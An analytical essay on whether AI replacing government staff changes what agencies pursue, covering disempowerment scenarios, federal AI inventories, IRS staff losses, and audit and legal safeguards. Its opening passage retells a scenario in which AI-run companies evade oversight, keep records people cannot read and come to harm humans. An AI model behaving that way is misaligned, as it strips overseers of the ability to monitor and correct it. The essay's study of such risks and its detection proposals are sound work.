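Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) takes this competitive pressure to an extreme in a story about the future, which Critch first published in 2021. Companies automate one department after another, and eventually their managers. The automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they all work at machine speed, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. Each pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its AI learned by imitating human business leaders.

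In the scenario, people at first enjoy plenty of cheap products. Board members gradually lose track of whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can easily read. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the scenario with executives who try to restore human oversight and fall behind their competitors. Some governments require people to make the major decisions, and others respond by offering tax breaks to companies that want to move. Once the web of companies can supply itself, it has no commercial reason to protect human wellbeing, and the companies eventually become harmful.

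This forecast depends on several assumptions all being true. AI must be able to do every job in a company, including the chief executive's. Companies without people must outcompete those that keep some. Governments must fail to agree on common rules, and the companies must be able to prosper by selling mainly to one another. The last would be a large change from today, when household spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy. The scenario is one version of the broader worry that people could gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing them.

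The main reply is that companies have owners. If an AI chief executive does what shareholders want, they can tell it to keep readable records and to stop if it is endangering them, and they can replace it if it refuses. On this view, competition alone would not cause the disaster. The scenario also depends on AI systems that don't follow their owners' wishes, so the remedy is to build systems that do.

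The reply is strong if nobody wants the outcome and everyone can see it coming. It is weaker if each shareholder would rather not be the first to slow down, or if the harm falls on people who own no shares. The mortgage lenders of 2006 did roughly what their owners wanted, but many of those owners did not understand what they were asking for until the loans failed.

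## Could AI hold an institution to its goal better than staff do?

Many of the people in the earlier cases changed an institution's goal without help from AI. Officials at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission made a weak law strong, and other officials hid unspent money from Congress. If officials often cause an agency to depart from its statute, an agency with fewer officials might follow its statute more closely.

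### Why legislators struggle to correct an agency

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why legislators find it hard to control the agencies they create. Hearings and budget reviews take up a lot of their time. A "fire alarm" system, in which the people a law is meant to help report violations and politicians respond, takes less. But either method works only if the agency believes that Congress can undo what the agency has done, and often Congress can't, even when it knows exactly what happened.

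For example, suppose a new law will require people on unemployment benefit to apply for a certain number of jobs each week, where before there was no requirement. The House wants two applications, the Senate four and the president six, and each of them can block a bill. The House would rather have no requirement than one above four, so they settle on three. The agency then enforces five. The House wants to go back to three, but the president prefers five and vetoes the correction.

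If the agency enforces nine, all three want a lower number, but they are now bargaining from nine instead of zero. The president will accept anything between three and nine, so the new law will probably end up above three. The original bargain is lost even though no politician has changed their mind. In the model, the agency and the politicians deal with each other only once, and McCubbins and colleagues note that repeated dealings can produce more complicated results.

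Their solution is to constrain the agency before it acts. In 1977, for instance, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record when making rules on air pollution and to state the basis for its decisions more clearly. Software looks like a stronger constraint of the same kind, though they were not writing about AI. A system set to three applications would require three in every office, and if someone changed the number to five, a complete log would show who did it and when.

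Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects automation to prevent the "slippage and shirking" that occur when an agency relies on thousands of officials. Officials may pursue their own interests, whereas a program optimises whatever objective its designers gave it. Even *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is mostly a warning about AI, says that a government run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and more efficient services.

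### Consistency, accuracy and the errors that remain

People applying the same law can reach very different decisions. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of disability benefit appeals decided by the fifteen busiest judges in one US Social Security office. One judge granted fewer than 10% of claims and another granted more than 90%.

Some of that gap could reflect different cases. But suppose two such judges, granting exactly 10% and 90%, each decide 500 similar claims, and half of the claimants in each group qualify. The strict judge must wrongly refuse at least 200 people, and the lenient judge must wrongly pay at least 200. A hypothetical system that grants 40% of all 1,000 claims and never pays anyone who doesn't qualify would wrongly refuse 100.

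| | Claims granted | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, at best | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| One uniform system | 400 | 100 | 0 |

The system makes a quarter as many mistakes as the judges and wrongly refuses half as many people. But all its errors go against claimants, while the judges err in both directions and their errors cancel out in the total. The agency therefore treats individuals much more fairly than before but spends 20% less than it should under the law. Both results matter for judging its operative goal. Changing one threshold might correct the remaining bias.

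Whether software does a particular job better than people is a factual question. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai complain that critics often hold software to a standard that people don't meet. Officials forget things, get tired, favour evidence that fits their beliefs and go along with the group. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), Coglianese and Lai cite two studies from 2018. In one, a program deciding which defendants to release on bail could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. In the other, a program choosing which factories to inspect for water pollution could have increased the number of violators found by up to 600%.

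These are estimates of what software could achieve. They also measure success by one chosen outcome, and finding more violators doesn't necessarily mean cleaner rivers. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) argues more generally that formulas and algorithms tend to outperform people, including experts, partly because they avoid random inconsistency. This applies better to a fixed formula than to a language model, whose answers can change with the prompt, version and vendor. An agency would have to test such a model on its own cases.

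Coglianese proposes having staff and software decide the same randomly chosen cases before an institution gives up its old process. A panel of experts could then examine the cases where they disagree. This would catch many errors by both staff and software, but not the errors the software had learned from staff, because the two would agree on those cases.

He also accepts that an automated agency might lack empathy. He proposes a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision, so that software could settle the claim while a person listened and helped. The Minneapolis welfare experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because mothers there brought up fewer money problems when the social worker who listened to them no longer handled the grant.

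### Accountability as a design choice

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that someone is still responsible when a machine gets a decision wrong, unless people design the agency so that nobody is. This answers the common objection that nobody is responsible for a machine's mistakes. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat the AI as the responsible party.

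In their view, an AI system in an agency is part of the agency's structure, like its hierarchy or its written procedures. An official may cite a procedure to justify a decision, but no one holds the procedure responsible if the decision was wrong. They argue that AI is too general and autonomous to be a simple tool, and that it is not a colleague because nobody can hold it to account. Punishment works on people through lasting aversions, such as to losing rank or freedom, but an operator can delete or rewrite anything similar in software.

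Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI:

- Identifiable people must answer for every decision that the AI affects.
- Staff must be able to check that its output is correct. They needn't understand how the model works inside. For example, if it marks the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both documents and see whether it is right.
- The AI must not weaken either of an agency's two purposes, which are carrying out the legislature's wishes and "stewardship", meaning keeping the state stable and capable over the long term.

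They accept that the two purposes can conflict, since a system that carries out new laws faster may also make the agency less able to resist an extreme government. But they argue that most agencies are inefficient enough to serve one purpose better without sacrificing any of the other.

The framework shows that accountability can survive automation, but not that it usually does. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. Michigan's investigators could have checked the cases the computer flagged as suspected fraud, but they still wrongly confirmed thousands of them. Schmitz and Bryson recognize this problem and distinguish officials with real discretion from those who are there only to take the blame.

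### What do institutions do besides decide?

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI will probably destroy the rule of law, universities and the free press. Its first premise is that institutions pass on knowledge and norms as well as producing decisions, articles or graduates, and that their members develop a shared commitment to the institution's purpose through everyday dealings with each other. Its second premise is that AI systems, because of how they are built, weaken these processes in three ways.

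On one account, AI systems erode expertise, because people who let AI think for them don't acquire the skill or teach it to others. The systems also "short-circuit" decisions by removing the points where someone could stop, argue or refuse. And they isolate people, who get used to personalised answers and become less willing to put up with colleagues and rules. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that, on this account, the damage mostly occurs when AI is working as intended, so fixing errors would not prevent it.

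*How AI Destroys Institutions* reaches a less absolute conclusion than its title suggests. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes the paper's closing warning, which predicts "institutional dissolution" if no rules limit AI. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026 by asking "relative to what?" His abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, says that they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts, universities and newspapers fall well short of that ideal, and AI might repair some of their faults. For instance, many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so their alternative to flawed help from AI is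 often no help at all. This is Coglianese and Lai's argument applied to other institutions.

Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, finds Perlman's question fair but somewhat beside the point. Perlman wants to weigh the drawbacks of each use of AI against its benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey are in effect arguing for precaution against an irreversible loss. Horwitz's own doubt about their paper is that respect for institutional roles was already declining before generative AI arrived, so AI may be speeding up a decline that has other causes.

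Perlman's objection is strong against the claim that AI will make today's decisions worse, but weaker against the claim about expertise. An office could decide more cases correctly this year while training nobody who could spot a mistake in ten years. Hartzog and Silbey would need evidence that expertise is lost this way and that institutions can't prevent the loss by deliberately training people. Horwitz places their article in "the prophetic genre" and finds its proposed remedies rather generic.

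### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, is about whole economies, cultures and states. It starts from the premise that these systems serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People influence the systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought.

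A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has reasons to educate its people and give them some say in government. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are often less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many other states would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring the results.

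The next premise is that no part of society can be relied on to rescue the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. Citizens would have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that people could permanently lose control over their future even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

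The link between being needed and being well treated is open to doubt. American cotton planters depended on the labour of enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need, and laws and political rights largely determine whether they can. Retired people, by contrast, do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

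These examples weaken the argument but don't refute it. Pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's work, and Norway taxes its workers heavily. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all human labour, so we can't tell from history what such a state would do. That also makes confident versions of the forecast hard to justify.

The argument needs some adjustment for a single agency. An unemployment office has never needed its claimants' labour, and claimants have always relied on votes, courts and sympathetic staff. The direct effect of automation is therefore to make the office less dependent on its staff. The larger argument would apply to claimants if politicians also came to need them less as future workers and taxpayers.

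### Can anyone write the goal down?

The case for automation is strongest when an agency can state its goal exactly. A machine-learning program needs an objective in mathematical terms, which Coglianese counts as an advantage because he hopes it will push legislatures to write clearer laws. But this need also limits where the argument applies. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese and Lai's short version of their case, makes clear goals and relevant, up-to-date data preconditions for using algorithms. Checking whether a factory's waste water exceeds a legal limit is a clear goal, but checking whether someone is "actively seeking work" isn't until somebody chooses a number to define it.

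Legislators often leave such phrases vague because they can't agree. In the invented bargain over job applications, the House and the president might have failed to agree on three applications and instead passed a law requiring "a reasonable number". An official who later programs the system to demand four makes the choice the politicians avoided. The official may also code the rule badly. An essay excerpted by The Living Library reports that programmers working for government contractors had no legal training and distorted policies when they turned them into code.

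Today's language models can decide cases using a phrase like "actively seeking work" without a numerical definition, which older software could not do. Because no one has to make the goal precise to use them, Coglianese's hope for clearer statutes loses much of its basis. How a model applies the phrase will depend on its training and instructions, and legislators might not learn how it does so unless someone tests it.

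An exact rule can also become the wrong one when conditions change. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, point out that legislatures give agencies so much power because they expect agencies to respond expertly to such changes. If half the employers in a region closed, a system that still demanded three job applications a week would be following the rule but probably defeating its purpose. The agency would need people who understood that purpose to notice the drift.

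### When leaders and the statute disagree

To judge whether an institution is faithful to its goal, we need to know whose goal it is. McCubbins and colleagues attribute it to the coalition that passed the law, including the president who signed it. They note that presidents have an advantage over Congress because presidents appoint the people who run the agencies, and they expect Congress to build in protections against this advantage. So the official who departs from the coalition's goal might be the head of the agency.

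The argument that AI prevents slippage mostly overlooks cases where the leaders themselves depart from the law. A program that makes clerks follow the law will apply a director's unlawful policy just as uniformly. Coglianese addresses this by requiring that the designers be accountable to the public and that the objective be consistent with the law. Robodebt failed that condition because it used an unlawful method. More automation would therefore tend to make an agency follow its statute more closely if its leaders want to follow it, and less closely if they don't.

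Schmitz and Bryson suggest having people test in advance whether a hostile government or an invader could quickly turn an agency's systems against the public.

It is also debatable whether the original coalition should have the last word. Discussing the legal scholar Lisa Bressman's work, McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) and Rodriguez (2008) separate the claim that Congress tries to "stack the deck" for certain interests from the claim that it should succeed. A law from decades ago might protect an industry that most voters would now like to regulate. An official who reads the law loosely enough to allow regulation is disobeying the old coalition and perhaps serving the current public. But voters did not choose that official, and they cannot easily remove her if they dislike her interpretation.

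### Whom does resistance protect?

Both sides agree that staff slow things down. Hartzog and Silbey value the delay because it gives people time to think and object. Schmitz and Bryson cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that an agency benefits from officials with different moral outlooks because they correct one another. On this view, even the things people often complain about in bureaucracy, such as its slowness to respond to new laws, are partly useful.

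Staff resistance can just as easily protect the staff or their own opinions. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found that American agencies facing pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and set short periods for making them, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. These tactics help agencies avoid pressure from lobbyists, which someone worried about industry influence might welcome, but also from the other branches of government, including elected politicians.

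Horwitz gives the example of the *New York Times*, where reporters protested in 2020 against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher later dismissed him. Horwitz thinks the reporters ignored the paper's traditional division of roles. In a well-run paper, he argues, the editor would have told them to mind their own business and the publisher would have backed him. The reporters could have answered that they were defending the paper's standards. People who resist usually believe, or at least say, that they are serving the institution.

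Whether people lose or gain by resisting gives some indication of their motives. Richardson resigned as attorney general over Nixon's order, while officials who hide unspent money keep their budgets. The test is imperfect, because people also make sacrifices for bad causes and sometimes benefit from doing the right thing. Judging how much an agency would lose by automating also requires knowing how often its staff resist on principle and how often out of self-interest. Neither side offers such a count, and both argue from well-known cases that may not be typical.

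## Is it happening now, and how could anyone tell?

By late 2026, US federal agencies were using far more AI than two years earlier and employed about a quarter of a million fewer people. Official records mostly explain the drop in staff without reference to AI. They show where agencies use AI and how many people left, but not which tasks AI took over from which staff.

### Counting uses of AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget publishes an inventory of AI uses in federal agencies. The April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Among projects whose stage was known, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage, according to an analysis of the inventory by the think tank Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal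 government* (2026).

The total rose by either 105% or 69% in a year, depending on the 2024 figure used. Global Government Forum puts that figure at 1,757 uses, while Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130. Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it began listing research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase from the higher 2024 figure would be about 50%.

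A count of uses is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial products together because listing every instance would be impracticable. As a result, a small pilot can have its own entry while a chatbot used daily by thousands of officials has none. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

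The entries most relevant to an agency's operative goal are the 445 that agencies classify as "high-impact", meaning AI is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). OMB requires agencies to describe how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for deployed high-impact systems lacked some of this information. The agencies may have run the tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't check.

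The words "principal basis" also leave a large gap, because an agency can say that the AI only assists the official who signs each decision, even if she approves most of its drafts unread. Brookings found 32 uses of AI that counted as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

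### Fewer officials, mostly for other reasons

The federal government had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, according to *Workforce Changes* (2026), a website run by its personnel office, OPM, though some defence data were incomplete. More than half that number, 141,084, had accepted an offer to resign and stay on full pay for some months. OPM attributes the decline to this offer, a hiring freeze, early retirement and layoffs, and doesn't mention AI.

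The pattern across agencies doesn't suggest that AI drove the departures either. The 22 large agencies covered in GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) together shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. The Education Department, which President Trump wants to close, lost over 45% of its staff. Homeland Security lost about 1%, although Brookings' figures imply that it reported roughly 240 uses of AI. The cuts may even have slowed automation. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that they removed many of the technologists who were supposed to introduce it.

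The IRS lost staff first, and AI was proposed afterwards as a way to make up for some of the loss. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the inspector general who oversees the tax agency, counts 31,273 departures in the year to January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. New hires reduced the net loss to 28%. FedScoop reports that in May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss. GAO later found that the same cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people during 2026 but that its headcount had hardly changed.

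The IRS lost many of its newest and most experienced people at the same time. TIGTA found that 43% of employees under 25 left, as did 40% of those aged 55 or over. The agency invited back 1,262 people who had taken a resignation offer, and 422 had returned by January 2026. This is evidence for the earlier argument that an institution cannot easily rebuild its staff, although here the difficulty arose within a year and AI had little to do with it.

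The Dutch government, by contrast, wants to cut jobs because of AI. On 26 October 2026 it announced a plan to cut 25,000 civil servants, about 15% of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports that some ministries, inspectorates and implementing agencies could shrink by as much as 60%. So far this is only a plan, and an economist at the bank ING pointed out that the government had followed earlier cuts with more hiring.

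In a ten-month trial in France, officials using an AI assistant spent only about 12% less time on writing tasks and 16% less on summarising documents. If those savings are typical, a Dutch agency that loses 60% of its staff would have to stop doing some of its work or hand whole jobs to AI. Handing over whole jobs is realistic, because current AI agents can do much more than help with drafting, but it would also remove the most human judgement.

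An agency that automates before cutting staff can more easily detect a change of goal, because it can run the software alongside the people who do the job and see where their decisions differ. At the IRS, many of those people had already left. If the agency's decisions look different in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new software or two years of understaffing caused the change.

### Exposure to AI is not use of AI

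Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, studied staffing in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. They started from published scores that rate each occupation by how much its tasks overlap with what AI can do. An agency's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how many people it employs in each occupation:

A = Σ (share of staff in occupation × exposure score of occupation)

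They then compared changes in exposure with changes in the share of routine jobs (administrative, clerical and manual work). When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its share of routine jobs fell by 1.42 percentage points, after controlling for changes in pay, headcount, age, education and other staff characteristics. The share of professional and technical jobs rose by 1.50 points. They conclude that agencies moved people into different kinds of work more than they eliminated jobs.

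The scores never change during the study, so an agency's exposure can rise only if its mix of occupations changes. Suppose an agency has 60 maintenance workers with a score of 0.2 and 40 analysts with a score of 0.8. Its exposure is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If ten maintenance workers retire and the agency hires ten more analysts, its exposure rises to 0.50 and its share of routine jobs falls by ten points, even if it hasn't bought any AI.

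The main result therefore seems to follow partly from how the job categories and exposure scores were defined. Pieroni and Rossello Roig reply that they took the two from separate sources, and that the result held up when they adjusted the scores for the average exposure of routine occupations. But they agree that their study cannot identify the effects of using AI, and they describe it throughout as a study of exposure. It also ends before the departures of 2025. Even a perfect measure of AI use would not show which goals the agencies' decisions served, since the same ten analysts could make a benefits office more generous or stricter.

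None of the studies described so far has measured a change in an institution's goals caused by AI replacing staff. A little-known study may have done so, but it would have needed data that agencies rarely keep: decisions from before and after AI replaced staff, the date each role passed to AI, and decisions from similar offices that had not yet automated.

### Which kind of change is it?

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars of gradual change had defined drift, layering and conversion without saying what evidence would distinguish them. Two researchers could therefore give the same change in an agency different names, with no way to settle who was right. Rocco and Thurston proposed observable indicators for several of these mechanisms and checked them against published research on political economy.

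The same approach works for an agency that is adopting AI. The signs in this table follow from the definitions of the three modes, with the IRS as the example.

| Mode | What an observer should find | What it would look like at the IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The rules stay the same while their effects change, and someone could have updated them but did not | The tax code stays the same, but complicated returns escape audit |
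| Layering | A new procedure starts beside an old one, and work moves across to it | Software takes a growing share of calls and audit choices while the old procedures remain |
| Conversion | The rule stays the same, but those who apply it adopt a different purpose | Managers give the audit software a new target under the same tax law |

The evidence for drift is fairly strong on staff losses. TIGTA found that about 33% of revenue agents, who audit individuals and businesses by going through their financial records, had left. If the IRS now checks mainly what software and letters can handle, wage earners with simple returns will face much the same scrutiny as before and business owners will face less. But TIGTA didn't count audits, so evidence of that shift is missing. Congress also rewrote large parts of the tax law in 2025, and a researcher would have to separate the effects of the new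 rules from those of having fewer people.

Layering is the best supported of the three. The IRS had 10 active uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, including voicebots that answer taxpayers' calls and tools that help choose returns to audit, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). Nobody has repealed the older procedures. But to show that the new ones are changing the agency, one would need to know what share of calls and audits goes through them each year, which a count of uses doesn't show.

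Conversion would be the most important change to detect and the hardest. Research on racial disparities in tax audits showed that the software's target affects whom the IRS audits, and a manager can change that target without changing the law. An observer would need the old and new targets, the date of the change and a record of the reason, such as a memo. Of the IRS's 126 uses of AI, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or counted as research.

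FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, told OMB about two AI tools that look for grants and job descriptions in conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. If the laws behind those grants have not changed, this fits conversion well. But the president announced the new purpose openly, and officials could have searched the files by hand. The tools probably make the search faster and more complete, and the search now involves fewer officials who might object to it.

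So the public evidence on the IRS shows new procedures and many missing staff. It doesn't show a new operative goal.

### What an agency could record

Agencies already have much of the information that would help, but it sits in separate offices and each kind can mislead.

| Record | What might suggest a new goal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who is granted and who is refused | Refusals rise for one type of case with no change in the law | A recession or a publicity campaign changes who applies |
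| Appeals and reversals | More reversals, especially on one issue | Most people never appeal |
| Complaints | A new kind of complaint becomes common | AI makes complaints easier to write |
| Reasons for resigning | Several people leave over the same practice | Many leavers give a polite reason or none |
| Changes to prompts and thresholds | Edits keep pushing decisions in one direction | A vendor's update changes results without an edit |

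Complaints have become much harder to interpret. Research by Chris Schmitz and others, published in August 2026 and described in The Straits Times, found 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", in which AI helps people send governments a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests. Most involve chatbots that write polished, legal-sounding text. An agency that treated people exactly as before could now see its complaints double. If it then charged a fee to reduce the volume, complaints would fall again, but some people with good cases would give up. Counts of complaints therefore have the same weakness as the figures on publicly recorded AI failures. Reading a random sample of complaints each month would be more useful than counting them, because a new grievance might stand out even as the total fluctuates.

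Reasons for leaving could be useful evidence, but OPM's figures don't capture them. The figures show how many people retired, resigned or took the resignation offer. Bloomberg News (2025) reported OPM's estimate that about 24,000 of some 317,000 departures in 2025 were involuntary. But a "voluntary" departure might be a planned retirement, a protest, or an escape from a threatened layoff. An outside body could ask leavers a few months later, when they no longer need a reference, whether they had been asked to do anything they thought contrary to the agency's purpose. Even a handful of matching answers from one unit would justify looking at that unit's decisions.

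The log of prompts and thresholds is the only one of these records that directly shows what someone decided. It needs to include the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the model version. A single edit will usually look harmless, but finding that 30 of the last 40 edits made it harder to qualify is much more informative, whatever reason was given for each. The federal inventory can't be used to track changes over time in even a crude version of this way. Some agencies don't give their AI uses permanent identifiers, so an entry can't be followed from year to year once its name changes.

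As the benefits office example suggested, the most revealing record may be how long the agency takes to correct wrongful refusals compared with overpayments. But someone has to find the wrongful refusals first, and few turn up without a deliberate search.

### Letting people decide a random share of cases

An institution could look for changes in its goals by having people continue to decide some cases from scratch for as long as the AI is in use. Coglianese's proposal, described earlier, was to have staff and software decide the same cases before an agency gives up its old process. Continuing the comparison afterwards could reveal changes that come later with a new prompt or model.

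A workable design would have these steps:

1. A computer outside the unit picks a random share of new cases.
2. The AI processes every case in the same way, so neither the system nor its vendor can tell which ones are in the sample.
3. For the sampled cases, the AI's answer goes into a sealed file with the model version. A trained official decides the case without seeing it, and her decision takes effect.
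4. Each month someone opens the file and counts the disagreements in each direction.
5. A panel reviews the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the change. In the invented benefits office that made eight replacements, half of the 16,000 claimants qualified, and the first replacement cut the share of all claims granted by 1.35 percentage points, from 45% to 43.65%.

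A simple comparison between the claims people decide and the claims the AI decides would struggle to detect that fall. Even if people decided half of the year's 16,000 claims, the office would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, because the two groups of claimants would differ by luck. Having both decide the same claims removes most of that noise. The number needed is then roughly

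n = 7.85 × D / d²

where D is the share of claims on which the person and the AI disagree, and d is the difference between the shares they grant. The figure 7.85 comes from the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change to detect | Difference in claims granted (d) | Assumed disagreement (D) | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replacement | 1.35 points | 5% | About 2,150 |
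| All eight replacements | 9.7 points | 13% | About 110 |

At 45 minutes a claim, 2,150 claims take about 1,600 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. An office with 16,000 claims a year can afford that. It should spread the work over several people, because officials differ a great deal in how strict they are, and one strict person could make a neutral system look generous. If two people separately decide some of the same claims, the office also learns how often officials disagree.

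The cumulative change is far easier to detect than any single step, but an overall sample can miss harm to a small group. If the new refusals all go to the 3% of claimants who have no fixed address, a sample of 2,150 will include only about 65 of those claimants. The office can sample more of these cases, but only if it has thought of the group beforehand.

The panel matters because disagreement between the AI and the staff doesn't show who is right, and the AI may be applying the law better than the staff do. The comparison also covers only decisions, so it would miss the help that counter staff used to give without anyone listing it as a task. Evidence of a new goal would be the agency leaving the threshold unchanged after learning that its system refuses too many people.

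### When the people start to agree with the machine

The design depends on the officials judging independently of the system, and that independence will probably weaken if they read its drafts the rest of the week. New recruits may learn the job from files that the AI decided. If the officials' judgments have moved halfway towards the AI's decisions, the 9.7-point difference in the example will be measured as 4.85 points. If they have moved all the way, the measured difference will be zero however large the sample, and the office would report excellent agreement between people and AI when nobody remembered how it used to decide.

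One remedy is to keep a few officials who never work with the system. They would need enough cases to stay competent, and over time they might lose touch with their colleagues and with changes in the law. They would also know that their decisions were part of a test, so they might take more care than staff with an ordinary caseload ever did.

Another is to save a few hundred old cases, with the decisions people made before automation, and slip copies of them into the work of both the officials and the AI every year. If both now refuse people whom the office used to pay, both have become stricter. The old cases have to stay out of the AI's training data, and they become less useful as the law changes. Some of the old decisions will also have been wrong or prejudiced, so the panel would have to judge whether a different decision was worse.

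An agency can save such cases only while it still has people who decide them without AI. The Dutch agencies could start now, before the cuts. The IRS can draw on old files and a history of random audits, but about a third of the revenue agents who could explain the decisions in them have left.

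## Which safeguards could keep an institution to its goal?

An agency that detects a change in its goal still needs a way to stop the change. Legislators and managers designed most existing safeguards for large, visible decisions, but replacing staff one role at a time is a series of small ones. The table applies each safeguard to the invented benefits office, where eight replacements lowered the grant rate for eligible claimants from 90% to 70.5%.

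| Safeguard | What triggers it | Would it stop the benefits office? |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of rule changes | A change big enough to count as a new rule | Probably not |
| Functions reserved for officials | Handing over a decision that belongs to government | Not if an official still signs |
| New York's ban on transferring duties to AI | Any transfer of existing work to AI | At some steps, until July 2028 |
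| Germany's limit on automating discretion | A fully automated decision where the law leaves discretion | Not if an official still signs |
| Human review of each case | One AI output about one person | Rarely |
| Cumulative review | The total change since the start | Yes, at the second step |
| Expiry dates | A date on the calendar | Yes, if people can still do the work |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | An instruction the model recognises as unlawful | Only if a step breaks the law |

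### Making the agency announce the change

In 2013, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced a paper form with a computer tool, which it at first used only to decide who was eligible for home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses still decided how many hours of care each disabled person would receive. In 2016, the state gave that decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to a set of questions.

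Seven recipients sued in January 2017 over the way the department had adopted the algorithm. They said it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department's public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. He barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The court therefore treated replacing nurses' judgement with an algorithm as a rule change that required public notice, even though the programme's purpose had not changed.

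The ruling did not bring back the nurses' judgement. A duty to give notice can make an agency explain a change, but it can't make the agency reconsider. A federal Medicaid official told the state that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The plaintiffs' lawyer disputed this, pointing out that nurses had used their discretion until 2016. Within days of the ruling, the department put the same algorithm into an emergency rule, which needed no public notice. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The court held that the department had adopted the emergency rule properly, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

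The plaintiffs could also show the court a large, sudden loss of hours. If the department had instead cut hours by 7% in each of eight software updates, someone with 40 hours a week would have lost less than three hours at a time and ended up with about 22. The department could have called each update a technical adjustment that needed no notice. A better law would require notice whenever the total change since the last notice passes a set limit.

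The main drawback is delay. By June 2018 the state said it had no lawful way to assess people, and it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments in a programme serving 8,800 people. If every update required notice, correcting errors would take as long as making cuts.

### Reserving work for people

Legislators can also forbid agencies from handing over certain work. A 1998 US statute defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Setting an agency's policy is one example. Congress wrote this definition with contractors in mind, and the record with contractors is discouraging.

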